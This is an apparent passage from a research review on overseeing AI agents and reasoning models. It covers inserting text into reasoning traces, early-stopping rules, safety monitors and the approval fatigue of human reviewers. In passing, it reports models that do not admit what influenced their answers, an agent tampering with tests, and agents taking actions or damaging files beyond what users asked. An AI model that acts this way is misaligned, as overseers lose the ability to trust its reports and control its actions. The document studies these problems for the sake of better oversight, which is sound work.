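An agent also has to correct what it has already done. In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, then reported times for the wrong route. *EchoChain* (2026), a test of voice assistants that users interrupt mid-sentence, describes a similar case in which an assistant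 acknowledges a user's wish to avoid caffeine but still recommends a drink containing it. It also lists two other faults, forgetting earlier requirements and answering the interruption without finishing the original request. An overseer should therefore check the agent's next action even after the agent accepts a correction.

When a model is redirected partway through a response, its earlier answers may do more harm than its earlier reasoning. *SteerSearch* (2026) trains models that search for information to switch to a new question mid-response. Leaving outdated reasoning in view reduced performance only slightly, but leaving completed intermediate answers reduced it more, especially for Qwen3. An overseer redirecting a model may therefore get better results by removing or explicitly cancelling its earlier answers and keeping the rest of the work.

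### Writing into the reasoning trace

The guiding sentences in the correction experiment are an example of a more general technique, Thinking Intervention. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) defines it as inserting or revising text inside the trace while the model is writing it. A program monitors the trace for a trigger, such as the start of the reasoning or the word "wait", and adds a prepared sentence. The model then continues as though it had written the sentence itself.

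If a user asks for a travel itinerary without commas, the program can begin the trace with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." Across four open-weight models, such sentences raised the share of responses that met every instruction by 3 to 7 percentage points. Part of the benefit came from repeating the instruction. For R1-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the gain was 6.7 points over the plain request but only 1.9 over a request that already contained a reminder.

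The effect on safety was larger. R1-Qwen-32B and its smaller relatives refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests in the XSTest benchmark. Starting the trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised the refusal rate by about 40 points. The share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the models answered, such as how to kill a Python process, fell by less than 2 points for the two larger models and by more for the smallest. A longer, more detailed safety statement made the models refuse even more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

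These results mostly concern a sentence placed at the start of the reasoning, before the model has made any mistake. The safety statement worked less well when the researchers inserted it in the middle or near the end. They suspect that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has followed a bad line of thought for long enough. They also had a second language model read and revise the trace as it developed, which is much closer to what an overseer would do. This sometimes worked better than a fixed sentence but required more computation.

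Later work, *ThinkPilot* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), improved the opening sentence by generating many candidates, keeping the ones that scored best, and combining or altering them over several rounds. For R1-Qwen-32B, the best opening reduced the score on a test of harmful output from 27.0% to 0.7%, and Li and colleagues report better results than with Thinking Intervention on safety and on following instructions. But they also choose the text before the run and do not adjust it to what the model then writes.

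In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested whether models can use or resist outside text inserted into their reasoning traces. To test resistance, they took problems that 15 open-weight models could all solve reliably and inserted reasoning about a different question. The models recovered and reached the right answer 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in programming. Ability on ordinary tests did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics score of the 15 but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

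Correct guidance helped models surprisingly little. Li and Goyal took problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and began its trace with correct reasoning from a stronger model. None of the ten models tested this way solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that all ten found hard. Even when the supplied reasoning already contained the answer, the models sometimes rejected it and got the problem wrong. An overseer who knows the right approach therefore can't assume that a weaker model will follow it.

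Both weaknesses depend partly on where the text is inserted in the trace. Distractions did the most harm at the very beginning, before the model had restated the question. When the researchers kept the model's first paragraph, average recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two models. Recovery also depends on training. Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's solutions inherited its poor recovery, even though those solutions contained no errors. Reinforcement learning then raised recovery by 15 to 29 percentage points, perhaps because it exposes models to their own failed attempts and rewards them for recovering.

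Inserting sentences also works better for some reasoning strategies than for others. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) compares Thinking Intervention with a method that changes the model's internal activity. The inserted text made the model use more of a chosen strategy in 19% to 82% of cases, depending on the strategy, while the internal method succeeded in 76% to 93%. Using more of a strategy does not necessarily lead to more correct answers. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested several ways of changing internal activity to make reasoning correct and found no consistent benefit. Stronger changes altered more outcomes, improving some and worsening others.

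Asking the model afterwards may not reveal whether an insertion influenced it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a hint into the trace that led models to leave an item off a list, and then asked why the item was missing. The models did not acknowledge the hint's influence. Overseers who write into traces should record which words are theirs, because a monitor may otherwise treat an overseer's sentence as evidence of the model's intentions.

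### Models that announce their working answers

An overseer could intervene more precisely if the model reported its working answer while reasoning. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, to do this. Whenever its working answer changes, a trained model writes a special marker followed by the new answer, then a second marker to show whether it will continue reasoning or stop.

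To make the training examples, the researchers cut existing traces after every step, told the model it was out of time, and recorded its answer. They inserted each answer into the trace at that point only when it differed from the previous one. The models then learned to imitate these annotated traces. This did not reduce their ability. On the 2025 AIME, for example, Qwen's score rose from 62.5% to 69.2%.

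Simply asking a model to report its answers had failed, because an ordinary model tends to stick to any answer already in its trace. In one check, Cui and colleagues gave an untrained model an early answer along with the reasoning that had led the trained model to change it, and the untrained model still repeated the early answer 73% of the time. This is consistent with the *SteerSearch* finding that leftover answers do more harm than leftover reasoning.

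An overseer can also write the markers to make a model stop when it was about to continue, or continue when it was about to stop. The researchers counted a forced continuation as successful if the model announced at least one more answer.

| Task | Qwen continued | Qwen stopped | GLM continued | GLM stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME mathematics | 30.9% | 100% | 34.4% | 100% |
| Cooking game | 84.0% | 55.0% | 75.5% | 63.5% |
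| Hazard game | 97.0% | 100% | 87.0% | 98.0% |

In mathematics, an overseer could always make the models stop but could seldom make them reconsider. Even when Qwen continued, it never changed its answer, and GLM changed its answer only 16% of the time. In the cooking game, the stop marker almost never worked at the first announced answer, though it worked more often later in the trace. An overseer who must be certain to stop a model should therefore cut off its output directly rather than depend on the marker.

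### Testing the safety result

The announced answers seemed most useful in the hazard game. An agent must cross a grid to collect a ball, a box and a key while obeying a rule such as "avoid water", and it can see only the squares around it. It fails if it breaks the rule too many times. A monitor checks each action the agent considers and stores the latest safe one. If the agent's final choice is unsafe, the monitor substitutes the stored action, or has the agent do nothing if there is none.

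| Qwen3-8B | Success | Average reward | Reward, counting failed games as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 46% | 4.86 | 2.35 |
| With announced answers | 46% | 4.64 | 2.45 |
| With announced answers and the monitor | 96% | 3.99 | 3.99 |

The monitor recovered a safe action from over 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe one. In these cases the agent had already thought of a safe action, so the monitor could use it without making the agent start again. There is much less to recover in mathematics, where models gave the right answer and later replaced it in fewer than 3% of all traces.

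The rise from 46% to 96% depended on a monitor that almost never made a mistake. The researchers built its rules from the results of actions in training games, and its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 99.54%. They also trained a language model to judge safety without reasoning first. During training, its F1 score varied between 12% and 66% on traces with announced answers, and between 22% and 49% on ordinary traces. A monitor with a score of 60% could miss four in ten unsafe actions and have four in ten of its alarms be false, so it would often save an unsafe action as the "safe" one.

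The experiment also doesn't show how much the announced answers contributed. They made no difference to the success rate on their own, and the researchers did not test the same rules on an agent that didn't announce its answers. The rules could have blocked each of that agent's unsafe choices and had it either try again or do nothing. That might have prevented nearly as many violations, though it would have wasted more reasoning or more turns. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that most of the improvement came from accurate rules.

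Safety also had a price. The average reward, before any deduction for failed games, fell from 4.64 to 3.99, or by 14%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a failed game is. If failed games kept a share $s$ of their reward, the agent without the monitor would average

$$2.45 + s\,(4.64 - 2.45) = 2.45 + 2.19s.$$

This equals 3.99 when $s$ is about 0.7. The monitor is therefore better if a game with too many violations is worth less than 70% of what the agent collected in it. A task where a violation means a deleted database easily meets that condition, but one where a violation is a minor breach of style may not.

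The test ran each configuration once on 30 game layouts, so the number of successes rose from about 14 to about 29. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the training and test games used the same kinds of rule and hazard, which made it easy for the monitor's rules to carry over. Someone supervising a general-purpose agent would have to recognise unsafe actions that no earlier run had included.

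Doing nothing is also unusually safe in this game because the hazards stay where they are. It would have been a good fallback for Grigorev's agent, too, since dealing with the duplicate resources could have waited. But in Horvitz's intensive care unit, the patient's condition worsens while the system does nothing, so a monitor would need a different fallback.

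## How often stopping early spoils an answer

An overseer who halts a model's reasoning may have no safe default and have to use whatever answer the model has so far. Several teams have measured how often that answer is wrong but further reasoning would have corrected it. Most of them wanted to save computing power, so they tried to stop the models once the answer looked ready.

### How an automatic stopping rule works

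An automatic stopping rule estimates at certain points in the reasoning, such as the ends of paragraphs, whether the model's working answer is ready. It then ends the reasoning or lets it continue. Many rules base this estimate on a trial answer. They copy the reasoning so far, close the reasoning section in the copy and have the model answer from there, leaving the original unchanged.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model has to find Allen's age in ten years. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109.

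| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The full trace ran to 1,060 tokens. A rule that stops when two trial answers in a row agree would stop after 128 tokens and return Allen's present age. Requiring three in a row would avoid this mistake, but the rule would then stop after 1,024 tokens, saving only 36.

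Agreement is one of four common signals.

| Signal | What the rule looks for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The model gives its trial answer a high probability. | Models can be confident of wrong answers. |
| Agreement | Several trial answers in a row match. | A model may repeat a mistake while it is still exploring. |
| Repetition | New steps restate earlier ones. | A model can go in circles without having solved the problem. |
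| Internal states | The network's activity resembles its activity at good stopping points in training. | The resemblance may not hold for another kind of task. |

Confidence is usually the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, its confidence is 0.956, just enough to meet a stopping rule's threshold of 0.95.

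*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, May 2026) combines the first three signals in a program called PUMA. PUMA compares each reasoning step with the one before and prompts the model for a trial answer only when the new step looks repetitive. It stops the reasoning if the model is more than 98% confident and gives the same answer, with about the same confidence, at the next repetitive step. A fallback ends long loops. Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy. When the researchers removed the repetition test for one seven-billion-parameter model, so that PUMA prompted it for a trial answer after every step, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 56.1%.

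### How many stops are premature

Min and colleagues found that the five models they tested wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. A stopping rule can't cut all of these tokens, because an answer can't be identified as the final one until the run ends.

To see how well simple signals identify that point, the researchers applied two stopping rules to completed traces. One stopped when confidence passed 95%, and the other stopped after three identical trial answers. They compared the answer at each stop with the model's final answer.

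| Rule | Stops with a wrong answer | Share of these that full reasoning would have corrected | Premature stops as a share of all stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 44.4% | 42.4% | about 19% |
| Agreement | 64.1% | 54.8% | about 35% |

The 42.4% and 54.8% are shares of the failed stops only. The last column is a rough estimate because it is the product of the averages in the other two. The remaining failures, about 26% and 29% of all stops, did not reduce accuracy because the full traces also ended with wrong answers. Stopping early does more harm to a model that is good at correcting itself. Of the five models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had the highest accuracy with full reasoning and would also have corrected the largest shares of its failures, at 57.4% and 66.0%.

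Complete stopping methods can do much better than these simple rules. The loss in accuracy depends on where a method checks the reasoning as well as on the signal it uses. DEER, which also relies on confidence but prompts for trial answers only where the reasoning changes direction, lowered average accuracy by 0.1 to 3.1 percentage points on three models. Answer Convergence, which stops when consecutive trial answers agree, lowered it by 23 to 59 points.

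Stopping early can spoil many answers while changing average accuracy only slightly, because it also keeps some right answers that the model would have replaced with wrong ones. Dong and colleagues therefore measure the "lost-correct risk", the share of all questions that the model gets right with full reasoning but wrong under the stopping rule.

They also test each rule before use, on questions with known answers. A rule passes if it spoils so few answers that this result would be unlikely if its true risk were above the limit. With a limit of 5% and a 5% chance of wrongly passing a rule, a single rule can spoil at most six answers in a test of 250 questions and still pass, or one in a test of 99.

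A learned rule that passed this test saved an average of 22.7% of tokens across 15 combinations of model and task. Cutting every trace at one fixed length, chosen by the same test, saved 20.5%. The guarantee covers only questions like those in the test. Rules moved to a different benchmark spoiled more than 5% of answers in 18 of 44 cases. Repeating the test on the new benchmark brought the share back below 5% every time.

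Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, found far fewer premature stops in an October 2026 experiment. They ran the same 768 questions with and without early stopping. Stopping early reduced the average time by 34% and the number of right answers from 654 to 652. The program stopped 369 runs early. Of these, 25 gave wrong answers, and continuing would have corrected only two of them.

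The conditions of this experiment favoured stopping early. The model was small, with four billion parameters, and chose from a list of possible answers. The researchers also limited its reasoning to 1,024 tokens, so corrections that would have come later did not count as losses. In separate runs without early stopping, doubling the limit raised the number of right answers from 657 to 669.

### Right answers lost by continuing

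Extra reasoning can also do harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes "verbose" overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from "harmful" overthinking, in which a model reaches a right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one. It attributes the harmful kind mainly to mistakes in logic and in reading images, less to mistakes in arithmetic.

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (November 2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues audited ten stopping methods using five models and eight benchmarks. They recorded a full trace for each question and replayed it to every method, so that all the methods were tested on the same reasoning.

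The comparison was a "hindsight oracle" that is given the right answer and picks the shortest of several reasoning lengths that produces it. On mathematics and science questions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.824 with full reasoning and 0.894 with the oracle. Some of that gap is luck, because a model that guessed among four options at five lengths would be right at least once 76% of the time, and the oracle would be credited with solving each of those questions. The gap is therefore a generous estimate of what a real stopping rule could gain.

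Some real stopping rules did badly. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) reported in *TERMINATOR* that their method, which reads a model's internal states after every token, shortened reasoning by 14% to 55%. In the audit, it reduced GPT-OSS-20B's score to 0.450, not far above the 0.381 the model achieved with no reasoning. Poor transfer may explain part of the drop, because Nguyen and colleagues retrained the method on mathematics alone, whereas the original training data included science and programming.

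When one method stopped with a right answer, the audit also measured how often methods that stopped later in the same trace gave a wrong one. For GPT-OSS-20B, the later answers were wrong 0.8% of the time on AIME competition problems but 13.3% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The highest rate for any model was 20.6%, on a test of whether models recognise false statements.

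Chance explains some of these reversals, since a model can give different answers from the same unfinished trace. To allow for this, the researchers chose random stopping points in a sample of traces and generated eight answers at each. For a trace with $K$ stopping points, they measured the average drop from an earlier point to a later one,

$$A = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{a<b} \max(\hat p_a - \hat p_b,\, 0),$$

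where $\hat p_a$ is the share of right answers at point $a$. If three successive points give four, seven and six right answers out of eight, the only drop is 0.125, between the second and third, and the average over the three pairs is about 0.04. A drop that small could easily be chance. The researchers therefore simulated traces whose true accuracy never falls and subtracted the average drop in those. What remained was an excess of about 1.2 percentage points, rising to 3.55 for GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Progress is therefore not strictly monotone, but the average departure is small.

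Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much larger loss of accuracy in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut traces from six models at many points and generated 16 answers at each. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9 points below the peak. The loss was 17 points on GPQA-Diamond and less than 2 on MATH.

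The two results differ partly because Guan and colleagues compare the end of each trace with its best point, while the audit averages over all pairs of points. Picking the best of many noisy measurements also exaggerates the peak. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of 20 points, the highest measured value would typically be about 73%, and accuracy would seem to fall by 23 percentage points even though it hadn't changed. Guan and colleagues also found that most later steps did not change accuracy, which means much of the extra reasoning was wasteful but harmless.

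On the two models the audit examined in detail, stopping too early was the most common cause of failure for most methods. Traces that lost a right answer for good, or kept switching between right and wrong, were less common, but stopping methods often failed on them.

### Right answers with weaker support

Stopping early can leave a right answer with too little reasoning to justify it. The audit had a language model score, from 10 to 100, how well the remaining trace supported the final answer. For right answers from GPT-OSS-20B, full traces averaged between 85 and 89 on four benchmarks. Traces cut short by three stopping methods that need no training scored 6 to 19 points lower, and those cut short by TERMINATOR scored about 60 points lower on two of the benchmarks.

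These scores measure only whether the written reasoning supports the answer, and the model may have reached the answer another way. Full reasoning also had gaps, so early stopping was not the only cause of poor justification. Using a different language model as judge, Min and colleagues found that PUMA's shortened traces were slightly less complete than full ones (64.8 compared with 67.6), but more coherent and slightly better at justifying the answer. Stopping only once the reasoning becomes repetitive may therefore preserve most of the argument.

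### When checking uses more than it saves

Trial answers use tokens too. When Min and colleagues ran DEER with Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on GPQA-Diamond, the model used about four times as many tokens as with full reasoning, and its accuracy rose by 1.5 points. On MATH, the same method and model used 23% fewer tokens than full reasoning. In programming, where a trial answer may be a whole program, the agreement-based method Dynasor tripled one model's token use and lowered its accuracy from 51.8% to 43.0%.

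The computation a check requires also depends on whether the computer can reuse its work on the text so far. Suppose a rule stops the reasoning on the age problem after 768 tokens and six trial answers. With reuse, the trial answers add only 28 tokens, for a total of 796, compared with 1,065 for full reasoning and its answer. Without reuse, the system has to read the trace again for each trial answer and each time it resumes, which adds 3,328 tokens of input. If each input token counts as a quarter of an output token, that is equivalent to 832 more tokens, and the total rises to 1,628, about 50% more than letting the model finish.

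Checking less often doesn't always save time. Zheng and Chen compared a learned schedule of checks with a more frequent fixed schedule. The learned schedule used 41% fewer checks, but the average run took 4.96 seconds instead of 4.55 because the program detected later that an answer was ready. The program also answered nine more questions correctly with the learned schedule.

### A rule based on the value of continuing

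Most stopping rules ask whether the present answer is good enough. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, ask instead whether further reasoning is worth its cost, as Hansen and Zilberstein's monitoring policy does. Their method, published in July 2026, sets a price $\lambda$ on each token and defines the value of a run after step $i$ as

$$V_i = \max\big\{A_i,\; \mathbb{E}[V_{i+1} - \lambda\,\ell_{i+1}]\big\},$$

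where $A_i$ is the chance that an answer given now is right and $\ell_{i+1}$ is the number of tokens in the next step. The rule stops when the first term is at least as large as the second. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least one percentage point.

A fixed confidence threshold can't distinguish between runs that are equally likely to be right now, even if only some would benefit from continuing. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, each additional token subtracts 0.001, and two equally common kinds of run both have a 10% chance of being right now. One kind will be right after another 100 tokens, for a net value of 0.9. The other will use 2,000 more tokens and still be wrong, for a net value of −2. A threshold averages 0.1 if it stops both and −0.55 if it continues both, while a rule that continues only the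 first kind averages 0.5. Ehab and colleagues prove that the ratio between the best rule and the best threshold can be arbitrarily large. In practice, the advantage depends on being able to tell the two kinds of run apart.

To learn the difference, they collected reasoning traces on about 40,000 mathematics problems, made the model answer after every paragraph and graded each answer. They then trained a small addition to the network to decide from the network's internal state whether to stop. The table shows the results at the setting with the best trade-off between length and accuracy.

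| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59% shorter, −0.7 points | 61% shorter, +0.7 | 7% shorter, −0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20% shorter, −0.7 | 35% shorter, −2.9 | 6% shorter, −1.5 |
| DRPO-7B, already trained to be brief | 19% shorter, −0.5 | 26% shorter, +0.1 | 54% shorter, −7.5 |

The method usually cut little of the reasoning on the hard AIME problems, where extra reasoning is most useful. The exception was DRPO-7B, which lost more than half its reasoning and 7.5 points of accuracy.

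OS-Pruner assumes that the model does not change and the developer knows the right answers to the training problems. It also forces the model to give a short final answer. When the researchers removed that restriction, the two smaller models often kept reasoning in the answer, which made the trade-off harder to control. They tested the method only on mathematics and left out training problems whose original trace exceeded 15,000 tokens.

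### Stopping a system for safety

An overseer who stops a system for safety weighs a spoiled answer against possible harm rather than against the tokens saved. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 and stopping spoils 35% of answers, the worst rate estimated above. Each stop then loses 3.5 on average. If an alarm means a 1% chance that the run will destroy data worth 1,000, stopping prevents an expected loss of 10 and is worthwhile. If the chance is only 0.1%, stopping prevents an expected loss of 1 and is worthwhile only if it spoils fewer than 10% of answers.

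The measured rates may understate how often stopping on a safety alarm would spoil an answer. The stopping rules waited until an answer seemed ready, but a safety alarm can go off at any point, including before the model has a usable answer. Alarms may also be more common on unusual tasks, and Dong and colleagues found that a rule's measured risk often fails to carry over even between ordinary benchmarks.

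Most of the models in these experiments had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the questions had answers that a program could check. Larger models might correct themselves more often, as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking did, in which case stopping them early would spoil more answers. None of the experiments stopped an agent partway through changing files or sending messages, where the main problem may be a half-finished job.

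A right answer may also be unsafe to use. If an overseer stops a run because its trace describes tampering with the tests, the working answer may pass those tests because of the tampering. The overseer would do better to discard it and start again, or to give the task to a person. Either way, work has to be repeated, and none of these studies measured how much.

An overseer should not use a rule designed to save tokens as a safety measure. Such a rule ends the reasoning when the answer seems ready, whether or not the plan is dangerous. The tokens after the first correct answer add little to accuracy, but they may contain text a monitor could use, such as a check that exposes an error or a remark that reveals what the model intends to do.

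## What intervention costs the people who oversee

An overseer can use a revealing remark in a trace only if someone is reading when it appears. In the earlier invoice example, every check cost 2 and caught a fixed share of errors. But people have other work to do, and in the largest test so far, they caught fewer problems the longer they kept checking.

### How people supervise agents in practice

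Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models, including Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It reports some figures per session and others per turn. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users | Share of |
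|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) | sessions |
| Interrupting the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% | turns |

A session can contain many turns, so the share of sessions with an interruption can be much higher than the share of turns interrupted. If turns were independent, a 5% interruption rate per turn would mean that 40% of ten-turn sessions had at least one interruption, and a 9% rate would raise that to 61%.

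Anthropic thinks experienced users still oversee the agent but do it differently. New users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and people who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who gave up earlier.

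An interruption is also weak evidence that the user caught an error. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in about 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough to carry on alone in 7%. Nobody counted the errors that passed without an interruption.

The agent stopped itself more often than users stopped it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its pauses it offered a choice between approaches, so the user didn't have to notice that there was one. However, the agent has no reason to ask when it is confident but wrong.

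All of this comes from one company's products, and Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the actions.

### Approval fatigue

People who repeatedly confirm the same kind of prompt tend to stop reading it, which researchers call approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person at the prompt is already pursuing their own goal, judging whether the agent is right, and predicting what its next step might cause, all at once.

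The 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts could reflect either inattentive users or a well-behaved agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer rate of 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently do object to some things, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands and published the totals below.

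| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Requiring approval from both testers and auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

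The setting alone can't easily explain a gap this wide, though the testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer guarding a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more broadly that judging an action may require information that the action itself doesn't contain.

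Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people choosier. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | User's standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
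| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the agent was running, and then mostly said yes when asked. Users had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Some of these actions may have been welcome, since nearly everyone in all three groups let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But about half of those asked under standing rules also let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

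Asking a reviewer to check actions more often can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention runs down. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows this in a model of a reviewer who tires, not in tests on people. In an invented example, an agent attempts ten dangerous actions in a day, and a guard chooses which of its actions to send to the reviewer. If the guard sends the 20 that look riskiest, they might include eight of the ten, and a fresh reviewer who catches 60% would stop about five. If it sends 200, they might include all ten, but a tired reviewer who catches 20% would stop only two.

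### What people miss in an agent's work

Reading a record of the whole run avoids the stream of prompts, but finding errors that way is slow. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which browses the web and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

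In the first study, participants used the agent for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three types of summary of finished runs. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because each type of summary was used with different tasks, but it suggests that a tidy account of the steps can hide a mistake in carrying them out.

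For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a fuller display and compared it with the ordinary one. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, and participants who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds instead of 271. But the paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two fewer right ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the old.

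Finished code gives similar results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

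Participants who found a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of that difference may be time spent on the repair, so it doesn't prove that those who missed a defect would have found it with five more minutes of reading. Seeing the agent fail openly helped participants catch hidden defects only briefly, if at all. They caught 12 of 24 in the task straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a sound task came in between, though both groups are small.

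### The work of planning, steering and reviewing

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The paper describes four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live, and reviewing what it produced. The developers rarely monitored agents live, and review took up most of the discussion.

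Developers planned ahead to make the agent's work easier to review. They drafted designs with the agent, wrote the crucial piece of code themselves, or cut a task into parts small enough to test separately. It was hard to know how much to spell out, because the agent made inconsistent choices when given too little detail, but writing out too much could take longer than the agent's help justified.

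Steering a run in progress was less reliable. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't recover, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and newer agents may respond better. Review also created less obvious work, because each fix could change code elsewhere and the developer then had to read everything again. To reduce that work, many developers took a good plan as evidence of good work, relied on passing tests, or skimmed. One read and approved every line because colleagues would depend on his understanding of the code.

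These accounts are consistent with the rise in interruptions that Anthropic measured. Even experienced users did not interrupt the agent in about 91% of turns, and someone can interrupt a run after only glancing at it. The developers interviewed also gave their agents small tasks, which left little to watch.

Waiting for an agent takes time and attention even when nothing goes wrong. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched for mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's traces illegible and felt the time was wasted. Those who switched to something else lost track of both tasks. The researchers then built a side panel that answers questions about the run and points out decisions the agent has made. In a test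 with 16 people, the panel made their attention feel less fragmented but increased their mental workload.

### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Delay | Attention | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A wait at each prompt | Many small decisions during other work | 86% of planted dangerous commands; 40% of unrequested actions |
| Approve a plan first | One wait at the start | Drafting and one careful reading | Not measured; includes anything the plan omits or the agent does differently |
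| Watch and interrupt | None until the user steps in | Continuous, or split with another task | Not measured; depends on looking at the right moment |
| Review at the end | None until the end, then possible rework | Concentrated, and repeated after each fix | 61% of hidden code defects; 46% of wrong web answers |

The last column can't be used to rank the four arrangements, because the people in these studies were looking for different things. No study here tested all four with the same people on the same tasks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm partway through rather than at the end, but that doesn't show they caught more problems that way.

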